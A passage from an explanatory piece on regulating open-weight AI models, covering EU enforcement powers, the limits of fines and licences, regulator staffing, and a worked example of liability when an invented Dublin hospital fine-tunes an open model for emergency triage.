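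Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, describe the same problem with open releases: one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in 2025 for more safety tests. Within weeks of its release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests, according to Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

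Penalties can also be too small to deter violations. A developer that saves $2 million by skipping tests still saves money after paying New York's maximum fine for a first violation, even if it is certain to be caught. The EU's fines are a much stronger deterrent. A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

### Can regulators reach everyone?

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the EU's powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. A company that sells to European customers has much more to lose by ignoring the Commission than a foreign group that gives away weights and has no European staff or income. If the group's model qualifies as open source and poses no systemic risk, the group doesn't even need a representative in the EU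 for regulators to contact.

The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model, but the order does not affect copies that people have already downloaded. Licences have a similar weakness. Özcan and colleagues note that Chinese researchers reportedly adapted one of Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, although Meta's licence forbade military use. China's own rules on generative AI cover both open and closed models, but they focus on matters such as content and intellectual property and pay less attention to the dangers of very capable models.

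Regulators also need staff. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). National authorities, which enforce many of the rules for products built on AI, have been slow to prepare. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight EU countries had told the Commission who their single point of contact would be.

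These problems are reasons for governments to fund regulators properly and cooperate with each other. The laws are still useful because many developers of powerful models want European customers, so the laws bind most of the large companies.

### Who is responsible when a hospital adapts a model?

Suppose St Brigid's, an invented hospital in Dublin, downloads an open-source model with 70 billion weights. The hospital fine-tunes the model on 50,000 of its patient records and builds a system that suggests how urgently each patient in the emergency department needs a doctor. One night the system rates a man with an unusual kind of heart attack as low priority, and he waits four hours.

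The original developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, which kept it below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The developer must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The AI Act doesn't require it to test whether the model can recognise a heart attack, and nobody could expect it to test every use that other people might find for the model.

By changing the model, the hospital could in principle become the provider of a new general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, this happens only if the changes are significant. The guidelines put the line at roughly a third of the computing power that went into the original. If each record has 1,000 tokens and the model reads each one once, the hospital's fine-tuning takes

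6 × 70 billion × 50 million ≈ 2.1 × 10^19 operations

A third of the original training is about 2.1 × 10^24 operations, 100,000 times as many as the hospital used. The hospital therefore takes on none of a model provider's duties. But if the developer has clearly excluded the EU, a company that builds the model into a system for the EU market may have to take over as the model's provider, as the law firm Freshfields explains.

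But St Brigid's is the provider of the triage system, because it built the system and put it into use under its own name. The Act treats emergency triage as a high-risk use, so the hospital has to manage the system's risks, test its accuracy, keep records and design it so that people can oversee it. As the system's user, the hospital must also monitor it for problems and assign trained staff to supervise it.

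The EU has postponed these high-risk duties until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, the hospital has to follow existing law on medical devices, data protection and negligence.

| Question about the mistake | Who is best placed to answer | What could get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Did the original training data cover unusual heart attacks? | The original developer | It need not give the hospital its documentation |
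| Did fine-tuning make the model worse? | The hospital | It may not have tested both versions on the same cases |
| Did the nurse have time to question the rating? | The hospital | Nobody may have recorded it |
| Have other hospitals seen the same mistake? | A regulator, if hospitals report incidents | Other hospitals may use different versions |

Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often miss the change. St Brigid's hospital therefore needs to test the fine-tuned model on real cases, including rare ones, even if the original did well in published tests.

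The open-source exemption makes the hospital's job harder. If St Brigid's had built its system on an ordinary closed model, the developer would have had to give it documentation of the model's capabilities and limits. With the open model, the hospital still has to test the finished system but has no right under the Act to that information. It does have the weights, so it can run as many tests as its resources allow. A large teaching hospital might consider the weights a fair substitute for the documentation, but a small one with two software engineers probably would not.

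The patient can seek compensation from the hospital for negligent care without resolving all this first, and the hospital can't defend itself just by saying that the model came from someone else. He would find it harder to claim from the developer. The EU's new rules on defective products, which apply from 9 December 2026, cover software but exclude free and open-source software developed or supplied non-commercially.

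St Brigid's could instead buy a finished triage system from a company that had adapted the same open model. The company would then be the system's provider, with a duty to test it and tell the hospital how to use it safely. The hospital would still have to make sure a nurse had the time and authority to overrule the system.
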